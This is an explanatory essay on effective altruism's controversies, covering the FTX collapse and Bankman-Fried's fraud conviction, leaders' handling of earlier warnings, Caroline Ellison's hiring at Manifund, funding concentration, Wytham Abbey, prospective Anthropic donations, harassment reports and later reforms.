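The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and announced that it would give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run it, and MacAskill advised it without pay. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, mostly for work on AI, pandemics and other long-term causes. It worked much faster than other large funders, partly because it gave more than a hundred outside people budgets from which to recommend grants. By the time FTX failed, the fund had given more than $160 million. About $33 million of this,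 or a fifth, went to organizations connected to MacAskill: $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $1.2 million to Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's apparent wealth consisted of FTT, a token FTX had created. The head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that he would sell his FTT, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX could not pay them all, because Alameda had used the money. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day with a shortfall of about $8 billion.

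Ellison pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution over three days. The Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Caroline Ellison Testimony & Transcripts* summarises her account. Alameda obtained about $14 billion of customers' assets, through deposits paid into bank accounts it controlled and through special access to the exchange, and later returned part of it. It spent the money on trading, investments, political donations, loans to insiders and repayments to lenders. In 2022 she prepared several versions of Alameda's balance sheet for lenders, and Bankman-Fried chose one that hid roughly $10 billion borrowed from customers. His lawyers stressed how much authority she had held at Alameda, but two other senior colleagues had also pleaded guilty and testified against him.

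In November 2023 the jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in March 2024. His lawyers argued before an appeals court in November 2025 that the jury should have heard evidence that FTX could repay its customers. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Caroline Ellison?* reports that President Trump ruled out a pardon in January 2026. Bankman-Fried himself asked for a new trial the next month, and he was still serving his sentence in September 2026.

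### What the leaders knew

Before and after the April 2018 confrontation, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky. At least three people warned MacAskill personally during 2018 and 2019. TIME reported that MacAskill and Beckstead repeatedly heard that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, refused to adopt normal business practices, had lied in his first months at Alameda and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

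MacAskill seems to have dismissed the warnings. In an email that TIME reviewed, a senior member of the movement recalled raising doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty and wrote that MacAskill had called them "rumor". Bouscal, who was with Mac Aulay during one of her calls to MacAskill in late 2018, remembered that "Will basically took Sam's side". Bouscal is a close friend and former partner of Mac Aulay, and some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier disputes at the Centre, so neither was a neutral witness. Most of TIME's other sources were anonymous. But the emails and the executives' document date from the time, and they support the main claim that leaders received serious warnings.

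The leaders gave the matter some attention. In the week after the bankruptcy, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* reported that people at the Centre had discussed his conduct four years earlier. He was on the Centre's board at the time and left in 2019, for reasons nobody has explained publicly. That year the Centre also looked into its dealings with Alameda.

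A former Alameda employee points out in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article* that none of the people who gave these warnings had accused him of a specific crime, and that prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019. The staff who resigned before FTX existed could not have known how it would treat customers' money, so the case against the leaders depends on what they should have predicted from his character. Professional investors, including the venture capital firm Sequoia, also invested in FTX after examining it.

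This is a good answer to the charge that leaders knew about the fraud, but it does not explain why they continued to recommend Bankman-Fried. In 2022 MacAskill offered to introduce him to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" Former colleagues had told the movement's leaders about problems including dishonesty, poor accounting and a refusal to accept normal corporate controls, and FTX's collapse involved much the same problems. MacAskill could have given Musk a more guarded answer without foreseeing an $8 billion fraud.

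Two inquiries followed, but neither settles this point. Effective Ventures, which housed the Centre and several other projects, hired the American law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates* that Mintz had found no evidence that the organisation's leaders knew of the fraud. Effective Ventures published only a short summary, so outsiders cannot tell what Mintz learned about the earlier warnings or how it judged the response to them.

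In December 2022 the Charity Commission, England's charity regulator, opened an inquiry into how the trustees of the British arm of Effective Ventures protected the charity's money and managed conflicts of interest. Beckstead and MacAskill were both trustees while they worked for Bankman-Fried's charitable bodies, Beckstead as chief executive of the FTX Foundation and MacAskill as an adviser to the Future Fund. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found it unclear at any given time whether they were acting for the charity or for the foundation. Until October 2022 the charity did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts, and it gave no training on how to handle them. It had financial rules but did not follow or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

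The Commission found no evidence that conflicts of interest over the FTX grants went unmanaged or that any trustee acted against the charity's interests. It praised the trustees without FTX connections for acting "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. They had set aside the FTX money and kept their two conflicted colleagues out of decisions about it. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of "no wrongdoing", which is a fair description of how the trustees handled the charity's money. The report does not discuss the 2018 warnings.

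MacAskill declined to answer TIME's questions while Mintz was investigating, then gave his account in 2024 on two podcasts and the movement's forum. He said he had heard that Bankman-Fried left people confused or misled, but could not tell whether this was deliberate, and had decided that Bankman-Fried was not deceptive in a way that mattered. He also said he knew nothing of the fraud and had been badly wrong about Bankman-Fried. The available evidence suggests he was telling the truth on both points. But he and the other leaders had given the benefit of the doubt to someone who was promising their movement a fortune, even though people with far less to gain had told them not to. A person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance "if [he] wasn't super wealthy".

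Torres makes the harsher accusation that MacAskill and others lied about how modestly Bankman-Fried lived. Effective altruists did help spread the picture of a billionaire with simple habits, although he travelled by private jet and lived in a $35 million penthouse in the Bahamas. Some had visited him there and could have corrected that picture. But he did drive a Toyota and share the penthouse with colleagues, and Torres offers no evidence that the people who praised his modesty thought they were lying.

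### Whether the ideas caused the fraud

Bankman-Fried spoke openly about his unusual appetite for risk. On Twitter in December 2020, he discussed a hypothetical bet in which someone with $100,000 has a 10 per cent chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for gamblers and investors, that person would stake about $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would stake around $50,000, because he valued each extra dollar almost as much as the last.

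This view has some justification for a donor. A person gets much less happiness from their tenth million than from their first, but the tenth million spent on bednets saves about as many children as the first. It therefore seems that someone who earns to give should accept risks that a selfish investor would refuse.

In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried on his podcast about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried had some reservations about the details but was willing to play repeatedly. When Cowen pointed out that he would probably be left with nothing, Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead reach "an enormously valuable existence".

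A hypothetical trader starts with $1 million and stakes all of it in each round of a bet, with a 51 per cent chance of doubling it and a 49 per cent chance of losing it. Each round multiplies the expected amount by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so someone who wants to maximise expected money should always play again.

| Rounds played | Chance of having any money left | Amount if every round succeeds | Expected amount |
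|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | $2 million | $1.02 million |
| 5 | 3.5% | $32 million | $1.10 million |
| 10 | 0.12% | $1 billion | $1.22 million |
| 20 | about 1 in 700,000 | $1 trillion | $1.49 million |

The expected amount grows with every round, but it comes entirely from a winning streak that almost never happens. A trader who never stops is practically certain to be ruined. A trader who follows the Kelly criterion stakes only 2 per cent of the money each round, so they can never lose everything at once, and they will typically have about $1.22 million after a thousand rounds.

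Greaves and MacAskill's argument for the far future faces a similar difficulty with tiny chances of enormous value. Bankman-Fried's case was worse in practice because he was betting other people's money. When Alameda's bets failed, the depositors lost their savings and the charities lost their grants, so the result was much worse than zero. A correct calculation of expected value would have included those losses and favoured far more caution. It would also have recognised that a small field such as AI safety has a limited number of good projects, so a second billion dollars probably does less than the first.

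A taste for risk can explain Bankman-Fried's reckless trading, but he also lied to customers and lenders. Ellison's testimony suggests that his utilitarian views linked the two. She told the jury that he considered himself a utilitarian and thought that attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" on utilitarian grounds did not work. She said he believed the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most good. She added that he would accept a coin toss that might destroy the world if winning would make the world more than twice as good. Ellison was hoping for a lighter sentence and had reason to blame him, but her account of the coin toss closely matches what he had told Cowen in public.

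MacAskill, however, had warned in *What We Owe the Future* that calculations in favour of harmful acts are almost never correct in practice, and that harming people is plausibly wrong even when it would lead to the best outcome. Two months before the collapse, Karnofsky wrote that maximising is perilous because nobody can be sure what to maximise, and that the movement depended on its members' moderation. After the collapse, MacAskill could point to years of published advice about honesty and common-sense morality. This advice was sincere, but much of it relied on the claim that wrongdoing usually backfires. Someone as confident in his own calculations as Bankman-Fried could accept that claim and still consider himself an exception.

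It is less clear that Bankman-Fried ever made such a calculation. MacAskill argued in 2024 that he probably had not, citing research by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who found that white-collar criminals seldom weigh the costs and benefits of their crimes. Ellison did describe calculations showing that Alameda could not repay its lenders without using customers' money, and these show that Bankman-Fried acted deliberately. But they concerned how to keep a company in business, and no witness described him weighing the lives his donations would save against the harm to customers. The Future Fund's grants came to only about 1 per cent of the $14 billion that Alameda took. He might have planned to give away far more later, but most of the money went to purposes common in corporate fraud.

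Sam Bankman-Fried's own statements do little to show whether he believed in the ethics he promoted. Days after the bankruptcy, he agreed in messages to the journalist Kelsey Piper that his talk about ethics had been mostly a front. He later said he had meant corporate good works and public relations rather than his deeper beliefs. At his trial he admitted mistakes and denied fraud.

Torres is right that the movement helped produce Bankman-Fried. It turned him towards finance, supplied Alameda with staff and cheap capital, and gave him a reputation for selflessness that FTX used in its advertising. Without this help he might never have controlled billions of dollars of other people's money. The evidence that the movement's ideas led him to steal is weaker. He was a utilitarian before he met MacAskill, he rejected the rules the movement published, and other people have committed similar frauds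 without such a philosophy. His beliefs most probably made the fraud easier to excuse, and his appetite for risk made it much larger.

### What the collapse cost

FTX's customers suffered the largest losses. In October 2024, a court approved a plan to repay almost all of them the dollar value their accounts had on the day of the bankruptcy, with interest. By then they had waited two years for their money and missed a large rise in cryptocurrency prices. Judge Kaplan did not accept such repayments as an excuse. He compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas, wins, and asks for a shorter sentence.

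The movement immediately lost money it had already begun to plan around. When the Future Fund's staff resigned, they warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Some grantees had already hired people or given up other jobs. Zachary Robinson, who took over the American arm of Effective Ventures during the crisis, estimates that the movement's core institutions lost tens of millions of dollars and years of work. The movement also lost the hope of receiving up to $1 billion a year. Coefficient Giving's spending stayed flat until 2024, so no other funder filled the gap.

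Charities also risked losing grants they had already received, because a bankruptcy estate can try to reclaim gifts that an insolvent company made before it failed, even from charities that accepted them in good faith. Effective Ventures agreed to return everything it had received from FTX in 2022, a total of $26.8 million. The British arm paid $4.2 million of this. When the American arm's proposed settlement of $22.5 million appeared in the court records, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, drew attention to it and guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the payment. Effective Ventures said only that it had secured the funding and that its projects would not have to contribute.

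The estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profit organisations without going to court, according to the forum post *FTX examiner report*. Its lawyers thought the smallest donations were not worth pursuing. The terms varied a good deal:

| Recipient | Received from FTX | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million | All of it |
| Lightcone | about $4.2 million | about $1.7 million, plus legal fees |
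| Manifund | $500,000 | Offered what was left; still in litigation in 2026 |
| An individual grantee | $33,000 | Offered about $6,000; no reply |

*FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* describes the individual grantee's case. The grantee had spent most of the money on the work it was meant to fund. The estate's right to reclaim the rest had expired in 2024, but the grantee thought it wrong to keep stolen money and offered to return it. When the estate did not answer, the grantee decided to give the $6,000 to Feeding America, an American network of food banks.

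Effective altruists also lost confidence in their leaders. Rethink Priorities surveyed members soon after the collapse and found that average satisfaction with the community had fallen by about half a point on a ten-point scale. Almost a third said they had lost substantial trust in its public figures or leaders. The damage to participation was moderate and seems to have been temporary. The Centre for Effective Altruism recorded declining engagement with its programmes throughout 2023 and 2024. FTX was not the only reason, since the movement also had other scandals and less money for recruitment in those years. In 2025 engagement grew by 20 to 25 per cent at every level of involvement, against a target of 7.5 to 10 per cent, though the Centre spent no more than before.

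Earning to give has recovered too. The share of survey respondents who chose it as their main way of having an impact rose by almost half between 2022 and 2024. Members apparently blamed Bankman-Fried's conduct more than the career advice he had followed. Meanwhile, Effective Ventures introduced stricter checks on donors.

### Manifund hires Caroline Ellison

Ellison received a two-year sentence and left federal custody in January 2026, about ten months early. In September, Chen and Carol (2026) announced in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* that she had a full-time job at Manifund, a small charity that matches donors with projects, many of them in AI safety. Ellison, the "Carol" of the byline, had worked there under that name since July, publishing articles and helping users who did not know who she was.

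Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, said he believed in redemption, and that Ellison had admitted her guilt, helped creditors recover their money and served her time. He also felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had helped finance his forecasting website Manifold and paid for the conference where he met his wife. He needed capable staff, and Ellison had already built a tool that found five- and six-figure transactions recorded wrongly in Manifund's database. Ellison wrote that she was deeply sorry for what she had done and understood why some people would not want to work with her. She said she had used a pseudonym to avoid a public announcement before she knew whether she would keep the job.

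Many effective altruists were furious. Cate Hall, an early commenter, thought the decision showed "truly terrible judgment" and would damage other organisations in the movement. Another reader noted that most of Chen's reasons were personal and asked whether he had considered any other candidates. Less than two weeks later, Toon (2026) reported in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* that Chen himself had wondered whether the appointment might "blow up quite badly".

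Robinson opposed the appointment on behalf of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He had once managed a grant programme for criminal justice reform and also believed in second chances, but he wrote that trust "has to be earned, not simply extended". He thought it far too soon for someone convicted of financial crimes to have influence over a charity's money. A recent conviction for financial fraud would rule a person out of a finance job at the Centre, regardless of publicity. He thought the movement had trusted Bankman-Fried's circle too quickly and that Manifund risked making the same mistake. The Centre would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as recruiting booths at its events. Chen called this response "entirely reasonable".

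Robinson's argument is stronger. Ellison deserves a chance to work, and Chen published Manifund's code and accounts so that anyone could check what she did. But many other jobs would have given her that chance without putting her near donors' money. The pseudonym was a more serious mistake. Donors who might have objected could not do so for two months, and Ellison's crimes had involved hiding information that lenders and customers needed. Chen apologised for the "minor deception", though he still thought it justified.

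Manifund also had a dispute with FTX's bankruptcy estate. Piancey (2026), in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*, pointed out that the charity was employing one of the people responsible for FTX's losses while it resisted the estate's claim. Austin Chen replied to critics that Manifund had passed on most of the $500,000 that the Future Fund had given for a scheme in which successful forecasters chose charities to support. The largest recipient was GiveWell, with about $61,000. Chen was considering a large personal donation to help settle the case because Manifund had only about $400,000 of its own to spend freely.

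Chen also stressed that Manifund was a tiny part of the movement, with two full-time staff and about $10 million in grants a year. Its size did little to limit the publicity. In November, *Where Is Caroline Ellison Now?* (Derschowitz, 2026), in Marie Claire, covered what had become of Ellison after *The Altruists*, a Netflix series in which Julia Garner plays her. Jacobin put a photograph of Ellison leaving court at the top of its article on the movement's spending. Chen said he was willing to use his own savings to settle with the estate if people in the movement would then accept her working at Manifund, but he doubted that returning the money would change most of their minds.

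## Disputes over money, power and the treatment of members

Effective altruism has no membership list or elected officers, so ordinary members cannot vote anyone out. Austin Chen did not need the movement's permission to hire Caroline Ellison, and the Centre for Effective Altruism could do little except keep Manifund's recruiters out of its events. Since about 2021, some members have argued that the movement's ideas are mostly sound but its institutions are not, because a few funders and leaders make the important decisions and answer to nobody. Leaders accepted part of this criticism but refused to let members control the grants.

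### A paper that might offend funders

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised their own field, the study of existential risk. They argued that its usual methods were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase the danger. They mainly objected to what they called the techno-utopian approach, which measures a catastrophe by how much of humanity's long-term potential it destroys. Supporters usually take that potential to mean an enormous, technologically advanced population spread across space. Cremer and Kemp argued that this builds one contested idea of a good future into what looks like a neutral analysis of risk. They also thought supporters of the approach were too quick to dismiss bans on dangerous technologies, and they wanted far more people to have a say in decisions about risks that affect everyone.

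Cremer's *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021) describes writing the paper with Kemp. It went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. Cremer and Kemp chose about half of the reviewers because they expected them to disagree. Many reviewers improved the arguments, but others accused the pair of bad intentions. Senior scholars warned them privately that criticising central figures could cost researchers their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy, and some tried to stop publication for that reason. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors", but admitted that they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

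MacAskill replied in the comments that it pained him to read this and offered to help find money for serious criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Another commenter wrote that whoever had warned Cremer and Kemp "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of EA Funds said the organization was interested in paying for critiques. Other readers thought the paper tried to cover too much and often made claims without arguing for them. One asked whether the threat to withdraw funding was "real or imagined".

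Nobody has shown that a funder punished Cremer or Kemp, but a funder can influence research without punishing anyone. When one organisation pays for most of the jobs in a field, researchers on short grants have to guess what it will want next year, and rejected applicants often cannot tell whether their project was weak or unwelcome. Dropping a critical project is therefore safer. Colleagues then see few critical papers, and the funder may conclude that most experts agree with it. Public assurances do little to change this, because applicants can't check them. Funders also have to reject bad work, including bad criticism, which makes unfair rejections even harder to identify.

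### The anonymous reformers

In January 2023, about ten members published *Doing EA Better*, a critique of the movement that ran to more than 20,000 words. Most worked on existential risk, and they stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers. They distinguished "shallow" critiques, such as a proposal to rate a programme 12 per cent higher, from "deep" ones that question the movement's basic methods, its prominent people or capitalism. In their experience, members welcomed shallow critiques and resisted deep ones.

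Their best example came from a 2022 contest for criticism of the movement. One pseudonymous entry, which won nothing, warned about the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. A commenter who gave further reasons to be wary of him received so many downvotes that they eventually deleted the comment. FTX collapsed later that year. The movement had asked for warnings and then ignored an important one, though a single overlooked entry doesn't prove that the judges were biased.

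The reformers also described close ties between funders and grantees. In May 2015 Luke Muehlhauser left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he was director, to join Open Philanthropy. Within two years Open Philanthropy gave the Institute $500,000, and its grants eventually totaled more than $14 million. About a tenth of Open Philanthropy's staff had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. In August 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, disclosed that several of its grants had gone to housemates and friends of the people awarding them. The fund later announced stricter rules but, according to *Doing EA Better*, seems to have stopped publishing these disclosures.

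*Doing EA Better* does not accuse any of these people of wrongdoing. Personal ties are hard to avoid in a small field, where anyone qualified to judge an application is likely to know the applicant, but that also makes disclosure more important.

The reformers are less convincing when they suggest that the movement's causes suit its donors "suspiciously well". They point out that AI is the threat most interesting to people who made their fortunes in computing, and that effective altruists prefer technical solutions to redistributing wealth. But Moskovitz and Tuna have also spent very large sums on bednets and hen welfare, which don't serve the interests of software billionaires. The reformers concede that the priorities may still be correct.

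Their long list of reforms included equal votes on the EA Forum, where some users' votes counted up to 16 times as much as a newcomer's, and a foundation to investigate the movement. Their most radical proposals were to split the large funders into smaller ones within three years, to have the movement make funding decisions collectively within five, and to have donors commit much of their wealth to trusts under the movement's control.

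### Who would vote on the grants

*The EA community does not own its donors' money*, an essay from the same month, gives the main case against these proposals. It argues that Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune belongs to them, and that being interested in the community's advice does not oblige them to hand over the money. Organisations could try to force them by refusing their grants, but this would put staff out of work and deter new donors. It also argues that Open Philanthropy's leaders know far more about grantmaking than a random selection of members. It allows for giving members more say over EA Funds, which belonged to the movement's own central charity.

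Moskovitz replied that he had seriously considered Cremer's version of the plan, partly because he disliked having the responsibility himself. He had asked Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at Asana, how to decide who could vote. Rosenstein's new organisation favoured choosing decision-makers by lottery, but he thought this could work well only for people who live in one place or for the whole world. Moskovitz feared that outsiders would join just to control the money. He said this had almost happened to the Sierra Club, an environmental group, in San Francisco in 2015. He also noticed that one of the top-rated funds on Giving What We Can's website was for climate change, and took this as a sign that voters would choose popular causes over neglected ones.

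Alexander Berger added that the usual moral arguments for democracy would extend power far beyond a self-selected movement. If the people affected by a decision should make it, people in Kenya have a better claim to vote on bednets than effective altruists in Oxford do.

These are good reasons not to let members control billions of dollars. They are much weaker reasons to reject Cremer's first step, which was to test different voting methods with small sums in a safe cause area. They also don't show that members should have no vote on anything. Many clubs and charities let people who pay a fee elect part of the board, and an elected seat at the Centre for Effective Altruism would not give anyone access to Moskovitz's fortune. Moskovitz himself suggested an appeals board for complaints about conflicts of interest or retaliation. Such a board would do more for a researcher in Cremer's position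 than a vote on grants.

### Wytham Abbey

In April 2022 Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey, a historic manor house near Oxford, as a venue for workshops and conferences. Open Philanthropy provided £17.3 million to buy, renovate and run it, on the understanding that Effective Ventures would sell it if it proved less cost-effective than the alternatives. Critics soon called it "the castle". *Doing EA Better* listed it among examples of waste, along with retreats in the Bahamas and money for undergraduates' laundry services.

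In the spring of 2024, Effective Ventures said in *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* that it would sell the house. Oliver Habryka objected in the comments that the real motive was public relations. He thought giving up useful projects because they looked bad went against the movement's principles, and predicted the house would either stand empty for years or sell at a huge loss. Others replied that a bad reputation also reduces how much good an organisation can do. One pointed out that local organisers whose own grants had been cut were having to defend the house to newcomers.

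Appearances were only part of the reason for the sale. Max Daniel, who led Open Philanthropy's evaluation, recommended that it stop funding the venue and that the house be sold. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had sought the money for the project, admitted that he had underestimated the cost of staff and maintenance, and that the house had hosted fewer excellent events than he had hoped. He still thought that keeping it might have looked wise by the early 2030s. Berger regretted the grant and said Open Philanthropy had lowered its standards because FTX's promises made money seem plentiful.

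Habryka was right about the price. The sale went through in November 2025, and Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reports that the house fetched £5.95 million, about £11.4 million less than the grants. At about $5,000 a life, health charities would have saved roughly 3,000 lives with the difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the grants partly paid for events and came from Open Philanthropy's budget for catastrophic risks. But a donor who had followed the movement's own advice about comparing costs would have wanted a much better reason to buy the house.

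The episode also shows how much power a main funder has. Effective Ventures formally decided to sell, but it had already agreed to do so if Open Philanthropy asked. Refusing would have put most of its income at risk.

### Grants to the movement's own circle

In November 2026, Jacobin made the broader charge that effective altruism had become "a playground and safety net" for a small, privileged group, and that AI safety was mainly a way to pass money around that group through conferences, think tanks and fellowships. It argued that AI safety failed the movement's own tests of tractability and neglectedness, because nobody had a reliable plan for making AI safe and investors had just valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

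The second argument is mistaken because investing in AI is different from funding AI safety. Investors bought shares in Anthropic because they expect it to make money by selling AI, and very little of its market value is money for safety research. Not having a complete plan is also a poor reason to stop looking for one.

Jacobin's figures do not establish that the movement is funding itself, because they show how much Coefficient Giving spends on each cause but not how many recipients belong to the movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism's conferences and other operations cost about 1 per cent of the $2 billion that Giving What We Can tracked through the movement's wider network in 2025. The claim that self-funding is increasing is also doubtful, since Coefficient Giving promised $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026.

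A narrower version of the charge is harder to dismiss. The people who sleep under bednets are not effective altruists, and researchers can use household surveys to check whether their children survive. When a grant pays for a fellowship in AI safety, the fellows, the teachers and the people who judge its success often know each other and hope to work for the same few organisations. Outsiders have no way as good as those surveys to tell whether the money achieved anything.

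### The money from Anthropic

The movement may soon have many more rich donors. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut in November. In January, Fortune (2026) had cited an estimate that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion, which would have made the pledge worth about $21 billion. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the debut price, into a new public benefit fund.

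Many employees will also have large sums to give, though most of their shares are locked up until spring 2027. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that effective altruism will have an "outsized influence" on these donations. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and two of his colleagues have publicly signed Giving What We Can's pledge, and dozens or even hundreds of others probably have too, according to Transformer. Singer called the windfall a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty.

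If the founders gave their $112 billion away evenly over 20 years, they would give $5.6 billion a year, more than five times what Coefficient Giving granted in 2025. A sum this large would change what a donation achieves. The Economist reported in August 2026 that the cost of saving one more child's life might rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more in the coming years. Berger argued that this would be good news, because donors would already have paid for the cheapest programmes, such as malaria nets, and would be moving on to more expensive ones, such as malaria vaccines.

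If the cost of saving a life rises from $5,000 to $15,000, each extra $1 billion saves about 67,000 people instead of 200,000, though the total number of lives saved still rises. The forecast assumes that the donors choose global health, and nobody knows how much of the money will go there.

The new donors would make the movement less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, as the reformers wanted. A researcher whom Coefficient Giving turned down could apply to dozens of other people. But much of the new wealth is in the shares of one company, so its value could fall for everyone at once, and FTX showed how dangerous it is to plan around money that has not arrived. The new money also creates a greater conflict of interest than Facebook's did, because researchers who judge whether Anthropic's AI is safe may depend on donors whose fortunes rise and fall with the company's share price. A researcher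 who found a serious fault in Anthropic's models would have even more reason to worry about funding than Cremer and Kemp did.

### Reports of sexual harassment

In February 2023, seven women connected with effective altruism told TIME they had experienced misconduct in the movement, ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. TIME interviewed more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts with others involved, with people the women had told soon afterwards, and against messages and documents from the time. Many of the women asked to remain anonymous because a small number of people control the movement's best jobs. Much of the alleged abuse took place in the San Francisco Bay Area.

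Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher, said that when she was 22, a prominent man in her field, nearly twice her age, argued to her that sexual relationships between older men and very young women were a good way to pass on knowledge. Her roommate confirmed that Joseph had described the conversation. Another woman flew to Britain for a job interview and found she was expected to stay with the influential man who had arranged it. She said he told her he had needed to masturbate before seeing her.

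Two women made accusations against a leader of a shared house in San Francisco where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. He denied them. In an online document where the residents discussed the matter, one reasoned that if between 1 and 10 per cent of people have committed sexual assault, the chance of living with someone who has done so was between 27 and 96 per cent. That is correct for a group of about 31 people chosen at random, but the residents needed to know whether the man had done what the two women said, and the calculation ignored their testimony. A mediator advised him to step down, and he did. The mediator gave the same advice to the woman who led the house with him, although nobody had accused her of sexual misconduct, and she did not step down.

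Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who had volunteered at the movement's conferences, wrote on its forum in November 2022 that its culture was hostile to women. Some commenters called her post bigoted against polyamorous people, who have several partners with everyone's consent, or said it would "pollute the epistemic environment". She took it down. Several women told TIME that such reactions upset them as much as the misconduct.

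Julia Wise, who worked on community health at the Centre for Effective Altruism, accepted that some people had been treated badly but questioned whether the movement was to blame for a problem found throughout society. She had received roughly 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. In a post from August 2022, she described weighing the harm to an accused person if a complaint was false against the harm to others if it was true. She preferred to restrict people's access to events as privately as possible.

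Neither Wise nor the women could show whether harassment is more common among effective altruists than elsewhere, because nobody knows how many people belong to the movement and many victims never complain. But the women's explanation of why it is hard to complain does not depend on the rate. A woman who makes an accusation can lose her job, housing and friends when the same few people influence all three. Polyamory is a less convincing explanation, since many people practise it without pressure, though it can increase the overlap between work and private life when a man with jobs to offer recruits younger women as partners.

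Other reports suggest that the problem extends well beyond the movement. *Why I Spoke to TIME Magazine*, by one of TIME's sources, blames the wider AI scene in Silicon Valley, where wealthy researchers have great power over young women starting their careers. In March 2023 Bloomberg described similar allegations among rationalists. According to quotations in *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities*, one woman's friends dismissed stories about male leaders as minor flaws compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. In Future Perfect's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), a journalist who considers herself part of the movement did not treat the wider problem as an excuse, but called the stories in TIME "horrifying and infuriating" and asked what had to change.

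Later in February 2023, a trustee of the British arm of Effective Ventures said publicly that he was the host in the story about the job interview, apologised and resigned. The community health team had known about the incident before TIME reported it, and Effective Ventures announced that outside lawyers would examine both his conduct and the team's response. The team belonged to the Centre, then part of Effective Ventures. The case exposed a weakness in this arrangement, because the team's staff had to handle a complaint about a trustee of the charity that employed them.

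### Nick Bostrom's email

In January 2023, a few weeks before TIME's article, Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to an Extropian mailing list in 1996. In the email, he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He called it disgusting and said it did not represent his views, then or now. But he did not reject the idea that genes contribute to differences in intelligence between groups, and said he would leave that question to people who knew more about it.

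The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words and said all people count equally. Many members thought the apology made things worse because it left the question open. Others thought he had answered honestly about a subject outside his expertise, and that the Centre had condemned him too quickly. Oxford University investigated, and that August, according to Bostrom, it told him it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. His Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, but it had been in conflict with the university's philosophy faculty for years before the email came to light.

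Oxford employed Bostrom, so the Centre had no power over his job, but it could choose whom to invite to its conferences and what to recommend to newcomers. The reformers had complained that its reading lists relied on a handful of thinkers, including Bostrom, so a scandal about one of them affected how outsiders saw the whole movement.

### What changed

In 2023 Wise, the researcher Ozzie Gooen and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy examined which reforms were worth making. They interviewed about 20 people in six countries and read nearly everything posted on the subject on the EA Forum in the past year. *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (Wise, Gooen and Donald, 2023) reports that they found few "clear wins", because thoughtful people often thought a reform others favoured would do harm. The project took about two months of one person's work. They had first called it a "taskforce", and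 later admitted that the name made it sound more official than it was.

| Demand | Result |
|---|---|
| Break up Effective Ventures | Its projects became independent; it expects to close |
| New boards and leaders | MacAskill and Beckstead left the board of Effective Ventures; Robinson now leads the Centre |
| Rules on conflicts of interest | Wise and colleagues wrote advice for grantmakers |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Wise and colleagues published a guide to raising concerns |
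| A full inquiry into the movement's links with FTX | Nobody had started one by November 2023 |
| Smaller, separate funders | The largest funder stayed whole and has grown |
| Collective control of grants | Refused |

The break-up of Effective Ventures is the most important of these changes. One board no longer has to oversee a pledge, a careers service and a grantmaking fund, and a failure at one of them is less likely to endanger the others. But each new organisation must fill its own board from the same small circle, and most still depend on the same funder. Wise, Gooen and Donald's *2023 project on reforms in EA* lists among its results advice on boards and conflicts of interest and a guide for whistleblowers, but these are useful only if organisations adopt them. Wise and colleagues also wanted more people to investigate suspicious conduct across the movement, but did not have the capacity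 to do this themselves.

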